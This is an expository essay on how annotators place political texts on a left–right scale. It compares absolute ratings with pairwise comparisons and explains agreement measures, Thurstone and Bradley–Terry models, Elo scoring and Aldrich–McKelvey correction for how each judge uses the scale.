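# Rating versus comparing: how annotators place political texts on an ideological scale, and what each method does to agreement

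## What annotators are asked to do, and what agreement means

In ideological annotation, people read political texts, from party manifestos to tweets, and judge where each one stands between left and right. They usually work through them one sentence or one post at a time. Suppose two annotators rate the sentence "The railways should go back into public ownership" on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and one gives it 30 while the other gives it 10. They may have read the sentence differently. Or they may agree that it is plainly left-wing, to the right of a call to nationalise the banks and to the left of a call to cut fuel duty, and disagree only about how far from the middle a plainly left-wing sentence belongs.

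A judge's *scale use* is their personal way of turning an impression into a number, including where they place the middle and how widely they spread their ratings. *Definitional disagreement* arises when judges have different ideas of what makes a text left or right, as they might over a sentence that demands both tighter borders and a higher minimum wage. The two can look alike in the ratings, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some have judges compare texts in pairs, some keep the ratings and correct for each judge's scale use, and others accept that much of the disagreement is real and should stay in the data.

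Political scientists use these judgements to locate parties and politicians. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, had experts and online workers code 18,263 sentences from British party manifestos, and used the results to estimate each party's position on economic and social policy. The same judgements can serve as *reference labels*, which developers treat as correct when they train or test a text classifier. Researchers also need them to evaluate language models. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, collected human placements of 900 tweets by members of the US Congress and measured how closely the models' placements followed them.

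### The response formats

In an *absolute rating*, or pointwise rating, the judge sees one item and gives it a value on a scale, which may have steps or be continuous. Benoit and colleagues used a five-step scale for economic policy, from very left to very right, with instructions that defined the dimension and gave examples. Le Mens and Gallego asked "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" and provided a slider from 0 to 100 that started at the centre. They did not define left or right, and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Participants could tick "Not Applicable" for a tweet without political content.

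In *Baby Bear*, a comparison of rating scales for product reviews and chatbot replies, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out that an opinion can fall between two steps of a scale, and that the gap between "slightly" and "moderately" need not equal the gap between "moderately" and "strongly". A slider has no steps, but its starting position may pull answers towards it. A visual analogue scale, a blank line that the judge clicks on, has no starting position. But none of these scales makes all judges use it in the same way. In an example from Han and colleagues, one reviewer gives five stars to anything that is not bad, and another keeps five stars for products that exceed expectations.

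In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two items and says which has more of a quality, in this case which is further right. The judge doesn't pick a number, so there is no personal scale to apply. The task's designer must decide whether to allow the answer "equal". Judges who can't give that answer have to guess when two items are nearly level, but allowing it brings back some of the problem with personal scales, because each judge must decide how small a difference counts as none. In an experiment on aesthetic quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from zero for one judge to 25.7% for another, and the judges who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Analysts also have to decide how to score ties. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) counted each one as half a win for both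 items.

A hundred items need a hundred ratings from each judge, but they form 4,950 possible pairs, so most projects that use comparison collect only a sample of the pairs. *Best–worst choice* collects several comparisons at once by showing the judge several items, usually four, and asking for the two extremes, for instance the most left-wing and the most right-wing. With four items, those two picks settle five of the six pairs, all except the order of the middle two. The judge has to hold all four texts in mind, and Han and colleagues cite an estimate that the method takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories.

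### Order, distance and zero point

All these formats estimate a *latent position*, an item's place on a dimension that nobody observes directly. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave an early defence of this idea in *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, where he compared an attitude to the temperature of a room. A thermometer reading is only an index of the temperature, and two indices seldom match exactly, so one infers the truth from their consistency. Thurstone conceded that opinions scatter in many dimensions, but he argued that calling one person "more" pacifist than another already implies a line, though the line may be purely conceptual. The researcher must therefore specify which line is being measured. For example, the belief that prohibition has increased smoking is an opinion about prohibition, but it does not help measure how far a person wants to restrict drinking.

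Positions on such a line have an *order*, with the bank sentence to the left of the railway sentence and the railway sentence to the left of the fuel duty sentence. They also have *distances*, since the railway sentence may sit close to the bank sentence or halfway between the other two. Thurstone regarded the unit of distance as the central problem, and wanted any two opinions one unit apart to seem as different as any other two. The line also has a *zero point*, where left gives way to right, which Thurstone drew as a neutral zone. Two scales can share the same order and relative distances but have different zero points, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Both put a week's days in the same order of warmth, and a rise twice as large as another on one scale is also twice as large on the other, but 0 degrees Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

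An absolute rating appears to give order, distance and position relative to the centre all at once: 30 is left of 40, ten points from it, and left of centre. A single comparison gives only order. Many comparisons can also give distances, but not a zero point, if the analyst adds a statistical assumption such as the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise results into one score per item. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that such scores are relative to a reference that the analyst has to choose, for example by making the scores sum to zero. With that choice, a hundred texts by socialists would spread out on both sides of zero, just as a hundred texts from a whole parliament would.

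Licht and colleagues had language models score campaign advertisements for negativity and compared the results with scores derived from human comparisons. Without worked examples, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ranked the advertisements about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.89. But Llama's typical error was more than twice as large as Qwen's, 0.29 against 0.13, because its answers bunched on a few values. Either model would therefore suit a researcher who only wants to sort the advertisements, but the choice of model matters for measuring how much more negative one campaign was than another.

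### Measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It is simple but easy to misread, because how often judges would match by chance depends on the answer format. Two judges who compare pairs of items by tossing a coin, with no "equal" option, agree half the time. Two judges who each pick a random whole number from 0 to 100 match on about one item in a hundred.

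*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how much the values that different judges gave to the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how much two values drawn at random from all the data would differ, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case of two observers, Meg and Owen, who sort ten items into two categories. They match on six items, so they differ 40% of the time. But because fourteen of their twenty answers fall in one category, two answers drawn at random would differ only 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or about 0.095.

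The versions of alpha differ in what counts as a large disagreement. In the nominal version every mismatch counts equally, so 30 against 31 is as bad as 30 against 90. The interval version uses the squared difference between the numbers, and the ordinal version uses the number of ranks that separate them. Krippendorff applies all three to the same data, in which four observers used the values 1 to 5, and gets 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval. The ordinal and interval values are higher because most of the mismatches were between neighbouring values, which count as small disagreements in those versions.

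*Correlation* instead measures whether two judges' numbers rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient uses the numbers themselves. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each judge's numbers with ranks, so only the order counts. With no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of texts that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the judges agree on 80% of pairs and there are no ties, their Kendall correlation is 0.6.

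Suppose Ruth rates five statements 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and Sam, who always rates 20 points higher, gives them 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80.

| Measure | Ruth and Sam |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement on the ratings | 0% |
| Nominal alpha | −0.07 |
| Interval alpha | 0.40 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.41 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1.00 |
| Percentage agreement on which of two statements is further right | 100% |

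Ruth's and Sam's ratings correlate perfectly but never match. The textbook chapter *Inter-Coder Agreement* explains that Pearson's coefficient reflects the distances between values, not their location. It would also stay at 1 if Sam spread his numbers twice as widely as Ruth. The disagreement still matters because Ruth puts the middle statement at 40, on the left, and Sam puts it at 60, on the right. A classifier learning to sort texts into left and right would get opposite labels for that statement.

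Ordinal alpha is easy to mistake for a measure of agreement about order. It ranks the values after pooling both judges' answers, so Sam's 40 and Ruth's 40 share a rank even though they belong to different statements. The constant gap of 20 points therefore remains after ranking, and ordinal alpha for Ruth and Sam is barely higher than interval alpha. Spearman's coefficient removes the gap by ranking each judge's answers separately.

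Alpha and correlation also depend on which items the judges see. In Le Mens and Gallego's study, the ratings of two randomly chosen judges correlated at about 0.53 across tweets with at least fifteen ratings, but at 0.20 across the Democrats' tweets alone and 0.26 across the Republicans'. Telling the parties apart is much easier than ordering tweets within one party, so including both parties in a sample raises measured agreement.

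### Single judges, groups of judges, and validity

The average of many judges' answers can be quite stable even when the correlation between any two judges is only 0.20. *Individual agreement* is how often, or how closely, single judges give the same answer. *Group reliability* is how closely the pooled results from two sets of judges match. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) presents group reliability as the correct measure for labels that combine several judges' answers.

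The Spearman–Brown formula links the two. Think of each rating as the item's position plus an error peculiar to the judge, and set the total variance to 1. If single-judge reliability is r, positions account for r of the variance and errors for 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the positions alone and shrinks the error variance to (1 − r)/k, provided that the errors are independent. The share of variance that now belongs to the positions is

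k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.30 and ten judges, this is 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Twenty judges would raise it to 0.90, and fifty to 0.96. Interval alpha can be used in much the same way as r because, according to the article on the software package *krippendorffsalpha*, it arises naturally from a model in which agreement is a positive correlation between ratings of the same item.

Le Mens and Gallego's data roughly fit the Spearman–Brown formula. Le Mens and Gallego split the ratings at random into halves, correlated the two sets of averages, and applied the formula to estimate the reliability of the full set. They estimated 0.92 for all tweets, 0.80 for the Democrats' and 0.87 for the Republicans'. A tweet had about sixteen usable ratings on average. By the formula, averaging sixteen ratings raises a single-rating reliability of 0.20 to 0.80, and one of 0.26 to 0.85.

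Experts show an equally sharp contrast. In Benoit and colleagues' study, exact scoring on the five-point scale produced a kappa, another chance-corrected measure of individual agreement, of only 0.41, while the pooled economic scores of six experts had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the group, and it equals the Spearman–Brown value when all judges' scores have the same variance. Under that formula, a reliability of 0.95 for six experts implies about 0.76 for a single expert, so pooling explains only part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.95. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of statistic, because kappa in its usual form treats scores that are close but not identical as full disagreement, though the two figures also come from separate rounds of coding.

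Averaging corrects for differences in how judges use the scale only under some designs. If Sam rates every item, his extra 20 points raise every average equally and don't change the order. If each judge sees only some of the items, as in Le Mens and Gallego's study, where participants rated 30 tweets each, the tweets assigned to judges like Sam end up with averages further to the right. A stable average also doesn't mean that anybody holds the average view. Half of a large group might place the sentence about borders and the minimum wage at 20 and the other half at 80. A second large group would produce the same mean of 50, even though no judge gave that number.

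*Validity* is whether a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture, and neither kind of agreement establishes it. Judges who all mistook an angry tone for right-wing content would agree closely with one another, and adding more of them would only make the wrong answer more stable. Benoit and colleagues therefore support using crowds only if the workers do not share a systematic bias, and they looked for evidence from outside the annotation. Party positions from their experts' sentence codes correlated at 0.91 with independent expert surveys on economic policy, and at about 0.8 on social policy. In a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, the scores that online workers gave to 36 speeches correctly separated the speakers who later voted for the subsidies from those who voted against. Votes provide a check on the scale that is independent of the annotators' judgments, but a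 single sentence about railways has no vote to check against.

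## The case for comparison: judges share an order but not a scale

When researchers have no outside check on judges' answers, they need questions that people can answer reliably. Supporters of pairwise comparison think that most judges see much the same left–right order in a set of political texts and disagree only when they have to turn that order into numbers. If so, low agreement between ratings is largely a product of the response format, and asking judges which of two texts is further right would reveal the order they share.

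### What a comparison cancels

Write a judge's rating of a statement as

y = a + b · (position + error)

Position is the statement's latent position, which the model treats as the same for every judge. Error is whatever made the judge's impression too far left or too far right that day, such as a misread word. The constants a and b describe how each judge uses the scale. A larger a moves all the judge's ratings to the right, and a larger b spreads them further apart. Sam always rated 20 points above Ruth, so Sam's a is 20 points higher than Ruth's and their b is the same.

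If one judge rates statements A and B, the difference between the two ratings is

y(B) − y(A) = b · [(position of B + error on B) − (position of A + error on A)]

The constant a cancels out. The constant b remains, but because it is positive, it can't change the sign of the difference, so it has no effect on which statement comes out further right. (A judge who misread the instructions and took 0 for far right would have a negative b, and all their ratings would be reversed.) The relation between impressions and ratings doesn't have to be linear either. One judge might rate every moderately left-wing statement in the forties and use numbers below 10 only for revolutionary ones. As long as a further-right impression always gets a higher number, the ratings keep any two impressions in order.

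Suppose three judges rate four statements, and leave error aside for the moment.

| Statement | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 95 |

If we take the first judge's ratings as the statements' true positions, the second judge has a = 40 and b = 0.25, and the third has a = 35 and b = 0.75. No two judges give any statement the same rating. Statement B is left of centre for the first judge, exactly in the centre for the second and right of centre for the third. The squared difference between two judges' ratings of the same statement averages 450, compared with 812 for two ratings drawn at random from all twelve. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 450/812, or about 0.45. Yet all three judges agree on which statement is further right in each of the six pairs that the four statements form.

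An analyst could have derived those six verdicts from the ratings, because each judge rated all four statements. But ratings in large projects are usually incomplete, which can put texts in the wrong order. If only the third judge rates B and only the first rates C, B gets 65 and C gets 60, which places B to the right of C although no judge thinks it belongs there. Supporters of ratings recommend trying to estimate each judge's a and b and remove them, but that works best if a and b stay fixed while the judge is working. For a comparison, they only need to stay fixed while the judge reads two texts.

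The subtraction does not remove error, and a comparison contains two errors where a rating contains one. It also does not help if judges disagree about the statements' positions. The model excludes such disagreement by giving each statement the same position for every judge, so the case for comparison depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Why the constants vary

The algebra doesn't show how much a and b differ in practice. Much of the evidence that people lack a steady internal scale comes from psychological studies of simpler things than politics, such as tones and lines.

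*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected experiments in which people had to identify single stimuli by number. In one, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, answered each with a numeral and then learned the right answer. They never confused two or three tones, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more and many with fourteen. Miller expressed such results in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of alternatives a person can tell apart. For pitch, the result was 2.5 bits, or about six tones, however many tones the experimenter used. People could identify about five levels of loudness and about four of saltiness. The mean over all the qualities Miller found was 2.6 bits, which he put at about 6.5 categories.

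A finer response scale did not raise the limit. Hake and Garner, whose experiment Miller describes, asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could use only the numbers of the positions that actually occurred. Both groups conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions. A slider for political texts has 101 settings, but a judge may have far fewer distinct impressions and must choose which numbers to use for them. One judge might use 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, in which case the two differ in b.

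People who fail at identification can still tell the same stimuli apart in pairs. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews an experiment in which participants separated two neighbouring stimuli almost perfectly when those were the only two in the set, but did much worse on the same two within a larger set. Performance barely changed when experimenters spaced a set of tones more widely, stretching its range from 420–563 hertz to 363–652. The participants could evidently hear the differences, but they seem to have lacked a fixed internal scale on which to place each tone. These results are the best laboratory support for asking people to compare.

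An annotator's scale can also shift during a session. In identification experiments, people's answers lean towards the previous item and, less strongly, away from the items before it. An annotator who did the same would rate a centrist tweet further right after a far-right tweet than after a far-left one, as if their *a* had changed. In one experiment with lines, the pull towards the previous item was stronger when the lines were dimmer and shown for less time, which suggests that the texts that are hardest to place would be affected most. Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong effects of preceding items when people sorted stimuli into categories, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, so replacing the slider with a few labelled boxes is unlikely to solve the problem.

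Stewart and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. They judge how far the current item is from the previous one and combine that difference with the feedback they received on the previous one. On this account, an absolute rating is itself a comparison with the previous item. Other psychologists dispute the mechanism. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that accuracy rises after a large jump between items and argued that the model could not predict this while still explaining other effects. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the rise but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the model. The case for comparison needs only the sequence effects, which were strong in every identification experiment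 Stewart and colleagues knew of.

We can't assume that the limit of six or seven categories for tones applies to political texts. Participants in these experiments usually learned the correct answer after each trial, which annotators don't. Texts also differ in many respects, while the tones differed in only one, and even one extra dimension helps: the capacity for locating a dot in a square was 4.6 bits, compared with 3.25 for a point on a line. Miller himself pointed out that people can identify hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Annotators also know parties and politicians that can serve as landmarks. Comparisons can show sequence effects too, since earlier experimenters found the same pull towards the preceding item in relative judgements of intensity.

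A judge's scale also depends on the whole batch of items. In the range–frequency theory that the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, a rating is a compromise between two quantities. The range value is how far along an item lies between the lowest and highest items in the batch. The frequency value is the share of the other items that lie below it. With equal weights and a scale from 0 to 100,

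rating = 50 · (range value) + 50 · (frequency value)

Suppose a statement at position 40 appears in a batch with others at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 80. It is halfway along the range, and four of the five others are to its left, so its rating is 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.8 = 65. If the others are instead at 0, 50, 60, 70 and 80, it is still halfway along the range, but only one of them is to its left, so its rating is 35. Changing the other statements in the batch has moved its rating from the right half of the scale to the left.

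Two judges who think exactly alike could therefore give different ratings if a project assigned them different random samples of tweets. Within each sample, though, the ratings still rise with position. Range and frequency effects, like a and b, distort ratings but preserve their order, so a direct comparison of two statements removes them too.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Comparisons can show how far apart items are as well as their order, which makes them more useful. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) estimates these distances from people's inconsistency. A person who compares the same two weights many times will sometimes call the lighter one heavier. These reversals are common when the weights are nearly equal and rare when they are very different, so their frequency indicates the size of the difference.

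In Thurstone's account, a judge's impression of a statement varies from one reading to the next. The impressions are normally distributed around the statement's scale value S, with a standard deviation σ that he called the *discriminal dispersion*. For a single judge, he did not regard the normal shape as an assumption, because the scale was an artificial construct that he could space to make the distribution normal.

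The judge calls statement 2 further right than statement 1 whenever the impression of 2 lies further right on that occasion. The difference between two such impressions is also normally distributed. Its mean is S₂ − S₁ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations from their usual values. The probability that the judge picks statement 2 is the part of this distribution that lies above zero. An analyst who has observed the proportion can work backwards. If x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that proportion in a table of the normal curve, then

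S₂ − S₁ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The correlation r reflects influences that act on both impressions at once. Someone in a generous mood who compares two handwriting samples will think better of both, which makes r positive. The difference between the impressions then varies less, because the shared influence cancels, much as a does. Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. Thurstone thought this effect was slight for complex material and was willing to set r to zero there.

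The full equation has more unknowns than any experiment could settle if every pair has its own r, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In Case I, one judge compares each pair many times and r is constant. Five items are then the minimum, since they supply ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case II replaces the repeated judgements of one person with single judgements by many people, as political annotation projects generally do. Thurstone thought this safe unless the judges fall into camps that like or dislike particular features of the items. For judgements of left and right, that is a large proviso. Case III sets r to zero, and Case IV allows only small differences in dispersion. Case V makes all the dispersions equal. With that common dispersion as the unit of measurement, the square root becomes √2, and

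S₂ − S₁ = 1.414 · x

If 75% of judges call B further right than A, x is 0.674 and the distance between A and B is 0.95 units. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931) uses the same proportion for opinions about prohibition. If three-quarters of observers call A more favourable to it than B, and three-quarters call B more favourable than C, the steps from A to B and from B to C count as equal.

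Equal preference percentages imply equal gaps only if the dispersions are equal, as Thurstone knew. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives a counterexample with three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the second gap is 1.5 times the first. A sentence that demands both tighter borders and a higher minimum wage would probably have a wide dispersion, and Case V would then place it too close to its neighbours. Thurstone's later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a criterion for deciding whether a set of data requires Case III or whether Case V is adequate.

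Researchers can also check whether the law fits their data. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone asked several hundred students which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, for every pair in a list of twenty. This produced 190 proportions, which twenty scale values had to reproduce to within sampling error. Thurstone called this "a rather severe test" of the law. Average ratings don't provide such a test, because they can be calculated whatever the judges had in mind.

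Even a good fit doesn't guarantee that the judges answered the question on the form. Thurstone gave students 1,500 forms with five different wordings of the question, including whom they would rather have as a neighbour and whom they would rather do business with. All five wordings produced the same rank order. He remarked that a student halfway through the form might have forgotten the question, and concluded that the answers measured general liking. Annotators comparing tweets could likewise start choosing the more objectionable tweet instead of the one further right, and their answers could still be consistent.

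Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called paired comparison "a far more sensitive method for appraising attitudes than the statement scales", though he thought it less generally applicable to social issues. His statement scales were lists of opinions that people endorsed or rejected, so he was not assessing the method of rating texts from 0 to 100. He also used a form of absolute rating to build those lists, having a hundred judges sort the opinions into eleven piles from one extreme to the other.

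### From Thurstone to Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model keeps Thurstone's picture of two varying impressions but gives the difference between them a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal one and has slightly heavier tails. The probability of a choice then has a simple formula. If each item has a positive strength s,

P(B is further right than A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) credits the model to a paper by Bradley and Terry from 1952 and notes that Zermelo had studied a similar one in 1929. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength, β, and make the βs sum to zero. Dividing the probability of B by the probability of A and taking logarithms gives

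ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(B) − β(A)

The gap between two scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that a judge puts one statement to the right of the other. If 75% of judges put B to the right of A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the gap between B and C is the same, the scores of A, B and C are −1.10, 0 and 1.10, with B set at 0. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds that a judge puts C to the right of A are 9 to 1, and the model predicts that 90% of judges will do so. If only 60% do, the three statements do not fit on one line as the model requires.

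Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% for the same pair, so the choice between the two models seldom matters much. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), prompted by a question about why anyone would prefer Bradley–Terry to Thurstone, collects the many arguments that lead to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Both models estimate distances from disagreement, whether between judges or between one judge's answers on different occasions. In the four-statement example, all three judges put D to the right of everything else. The data then set no upper limit on D's score, because moving it further right always improves the fit. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives a similar example from sport, in which the estimate for a team is infinite. Perfect agreement therefore gives the analyst an order but no distances. Estimates from near-unanimous pairs are also unstable. Under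 Case V, one extra vote in a hundred moves the estimated distance roughly ten times as far when the split is 98 to 2 as when it is 55 to 45, and Thurstone gave such pairs less weight. Comparisons are most informative about distance when the two texts are close enough that some judges put them in the "wrong" order.

The distances also depend on how careful the judges are. If every judge tossed a coin on a fifth of the pairs, a true split of 75 to 25 would become 70 to 30, and the gap would shrink from 1.10 to 0.85. The order would stay the same. So comparison removes each judge's personal spread of numbers, but the unit of the resulting scale depends on how consistent the judges are, and the units may not match between two projects with different judges.

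*Elo scoring*, a system familiar from chess, reaches similar scores by updating them after each comparison. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, recommend it for annotation because it is simple. The expected result for A against B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

where R is an item's current score. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a 75% preference corresponds to about 191 points. After the comparison, A's new score is

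R(A) + k · (S(A) − E(A))

where S(A) is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k is the most that a score can change at once. Suppose k is 32 and two items start level. The winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If the winner had already been the favourite at 75%, it would gain only 8, but an upset would cost it 24. Every gain is another item's loss, so the average score never changes. The final scores depend somewhat on the order in which the comparisons go in, and Narimanzadeh and colleagues found it helpful to run through them several times in random order.

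### Perception and personal threshold

Narimanzadeh and colleagues separate two ways in which raters can differ. Their main example is toxicity in online comments, but the scheme carries over to ideology. An item has observable features, X, and each rater gives every feature a weight, ω. The strength that the rater perceives is the weighted sum

θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + …

with the squared weights adding up to 1. Differences in the weights are differences in what the rater thinks the quality consists of. The rater then has to turn θ into an answer. For a yes/no label they check whether θ exceeds a *personal threshold*, and people's thresholds differ even when their perceptions don't. For a comparison they check which of two items has the higher θ, and no threshold is involved.

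The threshold corresponds to *a* in the judge model. Comparison removes it, but can't remove differences in the weights. In the earlier sentence about borders and wages, suppose the demand for tighter borders scores +1 and the demand for a higher minimum wage scores −1. A rater with weights of 0.8 for borders and 0.6 for wages perceives the sentence as slightly right-wing (0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2), while a rater with the weights reversed perceives it as slightly left-wing (−0.2). The two raters therefore give opposite answers when they compare it with a sentence that scores zero on both features.

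Narimanzadeh and colleagues simulated 100 raters and 512 items to measure the benefit of removing thresholds. The items' true values were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correct label for an item was "yes" if its value was above 0. Under the voting method, three raters labeled each item "yes" or "no", and the majority decided. Under the comparison method, raters judged randomly chosen pairs, and items with an Elo score above 0 got a "yes". The researchers compared both sets of labels with the correct ones using the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" labels that are correct with the share of true "yes" items that the method finds.

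The more the raters' thresholds varied, the greater the advantage of comparison over voting. When thresholds varied widely, comparison outperformed voting for the same number of judgements, although the gap narrowed slightly as the number of votes per item rose. When raters' perceptions varied more, the two methods did equally well with as many comparisons as votes. Comparison did better only when raters made more comparisons while voting stayed at three votes per item. This matches the algebra, which shows that comparison needs extra judgements to improve on voting when raters differ in perception, but not when they differ in how they use the scale.

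Raters could also declare a tie when two items seemed close. Moderate use of ties improved the results, because each tie drew the two scores together. The benefit peaked when raters treated gaps of up to 0.8 as ties. With a cutoff of 2, raters would usually call even items at the 20th and 80th percentiles equal, and the scores lost information. But every simulated rater had the same cutoff, while real judges differ greatly in how readily they declare a tie, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of allowing ties.

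In another test, half the items had an irrelevant feature that made raters perceive them as lower, as a profile picture might affect judgements of a comment. Both methods showed this bias, but it was smaller with comparison. Part of the improvement probably comes from how Elo scores are centred. Their average is fixed at zero, so pushing half the items down pushes the other half up. The affected items end up less far below the dividing line, but the unaffected ones get too many "yes" labels. The test didn't count this second error because it measured bias only on the affected items.

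The fixed average also helps comparison in the main results. The true dividing line was at 0, which was also the mean of the items, so the average Elo score was the right cut-off. In a collection of political texts, the mean may not fall on the dividing line. If most of the texts came from socialists, classifying them by the sign of their Elo scores would mislabel many left-wing texts as right-wing.

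The simulation also tested comparison against a weak alternative. A majority vote on yes/no labels discards how strongly each rater perceives an item, which a slider from 0 to 100 would record. In this simulation, the majority of three votes is the same as the sign of the median of the three raters' perceptions, each measured from that rater's own threshold. With normally distributed errors, the mean of three values has about a quarter less variance than the median, so averaging three slider ratings should beat voting if the raters' b values are similar. Narimanzadeh and colleagues expect the opposite, because they think finer scales give raters more room to differ in how they translate a perception into an answer. They therefore think their results understate the advantage of comparison. The simulation can't settle the matter, since its raters had thresholds but no b. The team's study with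 human raters, who compared 41 Twitter conversations about climate change in all 820 possible pairs, can't settle it either, because it examined how many comparisons the method needs and collected no votes or ratings of the same conversations.

Comparisons can also convey less information than continuous ratings. An answer with two options carries at most one bit, while a single absolute judgement can carry 2.6 by Miller's average. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran a variety of tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Comparisons had less noise per judgement and were typically quicker to make, but they typically provided less information. When the researchers fitted statistical models to the data, comparing gave smaller errors in the final estimates only for tasks in which the noise in the comparisons was low enough. *Estimation from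 Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses mathematically how much lower that noise has to be when each method uses the same number of judgements. For political texts, the answer depends on how much of the noise in ratings comes from a and b, and on whether an analyst can remove that part without giving up the ratings.

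## The case for ratings: correct for each judge's use of the scale

Supporters of ratings accept that judges use the scale differently, but they think the differences are regular enough to estimate and remove. They also think that a project that switches to comparisons loses information it can't get back.

### What comparisons leave out

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, and adding a constant c to every score leaves the gap unchanged:

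(β(B) + c) − (β(A) + c) = β(B) − β(A)

Adding the same number to every text's score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show that a whole set of texts belongs further left. Suppose judges compare five sentences from socialist pamphlets, and the scores come out at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Scores of −12, −11, −10, −9 and −8 would fit the answers equally well. The most right-wing of the five sentences gets a score of 2, even if it calls for free school meals and every judge would have put it at 30 on a slider.

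An editor with ten summaries of a budget speech may want to know whether any of them is neutral. Comparing the summaries with each other can show which is furthest right, but not whether any is neutral. A study's designers can add a text they consider neutral and measure the others from it, but they have to make an absolute judgement to choose that text.

Ratings also measure distance directly. In the earlier example of three judges and four statements, comparisons gave no distances because the judges agreed on every pair. The ratings show that the statements are evenly spaced, because each judge left equal gaps between them, with gaps of 20 points for one judge, 5 for another and 15 for the third.

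Each judge uses their own zero point and unit, so the raw ratings of judges like Ruth and Sam aren't enough to tell whether a statement is left-wing.

### Estimating each judge's shift and stretch

Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling*, faced the same problem in surveys from 1968 and 1972, in which American voters had placed presidential candidates on seven-point issue scales. They assumed that each candidate has one true position, and that each voter perceives it with some random error, then distorts that perception linearly when answering. This is the judge model, where a is the voter's *shift* and b is the voter's *stretch*.

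Nobody observes the true positions, so the method has to estimate them together with the distortions. Poole, in *The Relationship Between the Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling Solution and the Individual Differences Problem*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

1. Propose a position for every item.
2. For each judge, use least-squares regression to find the α and β that bring α + β · rating as close as possible to the proposed positions. In the judge model, β is 1/b and α is −a/b, so this step undoes the stretch and the shift.
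3. Square the gaps that remain and add them up over all judges and items.
4. Choose the positions that make the total smallest.

Setting every item's position and every α and β to 0 trivially gives a total of zero. Aldrich and McKelvey ruled this out by requiring the positions to average zero and their squares to sum to one. The best positions then come from a single matrix calculation. Each judge's ratings define a matrix that turns any proposed set of positions into the nearest set obtainable by shifting and stretching those ratings. The solution is the set of positions that the sum of these matrices distorts least (formally, an eigenvector of that sum).

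For the three judges and four statements, the method puts A, B, C and D at −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67. Each judge's corrected ratings match these values exactly, so interval alpha rises from 0.45 for the raw ratings to 1.

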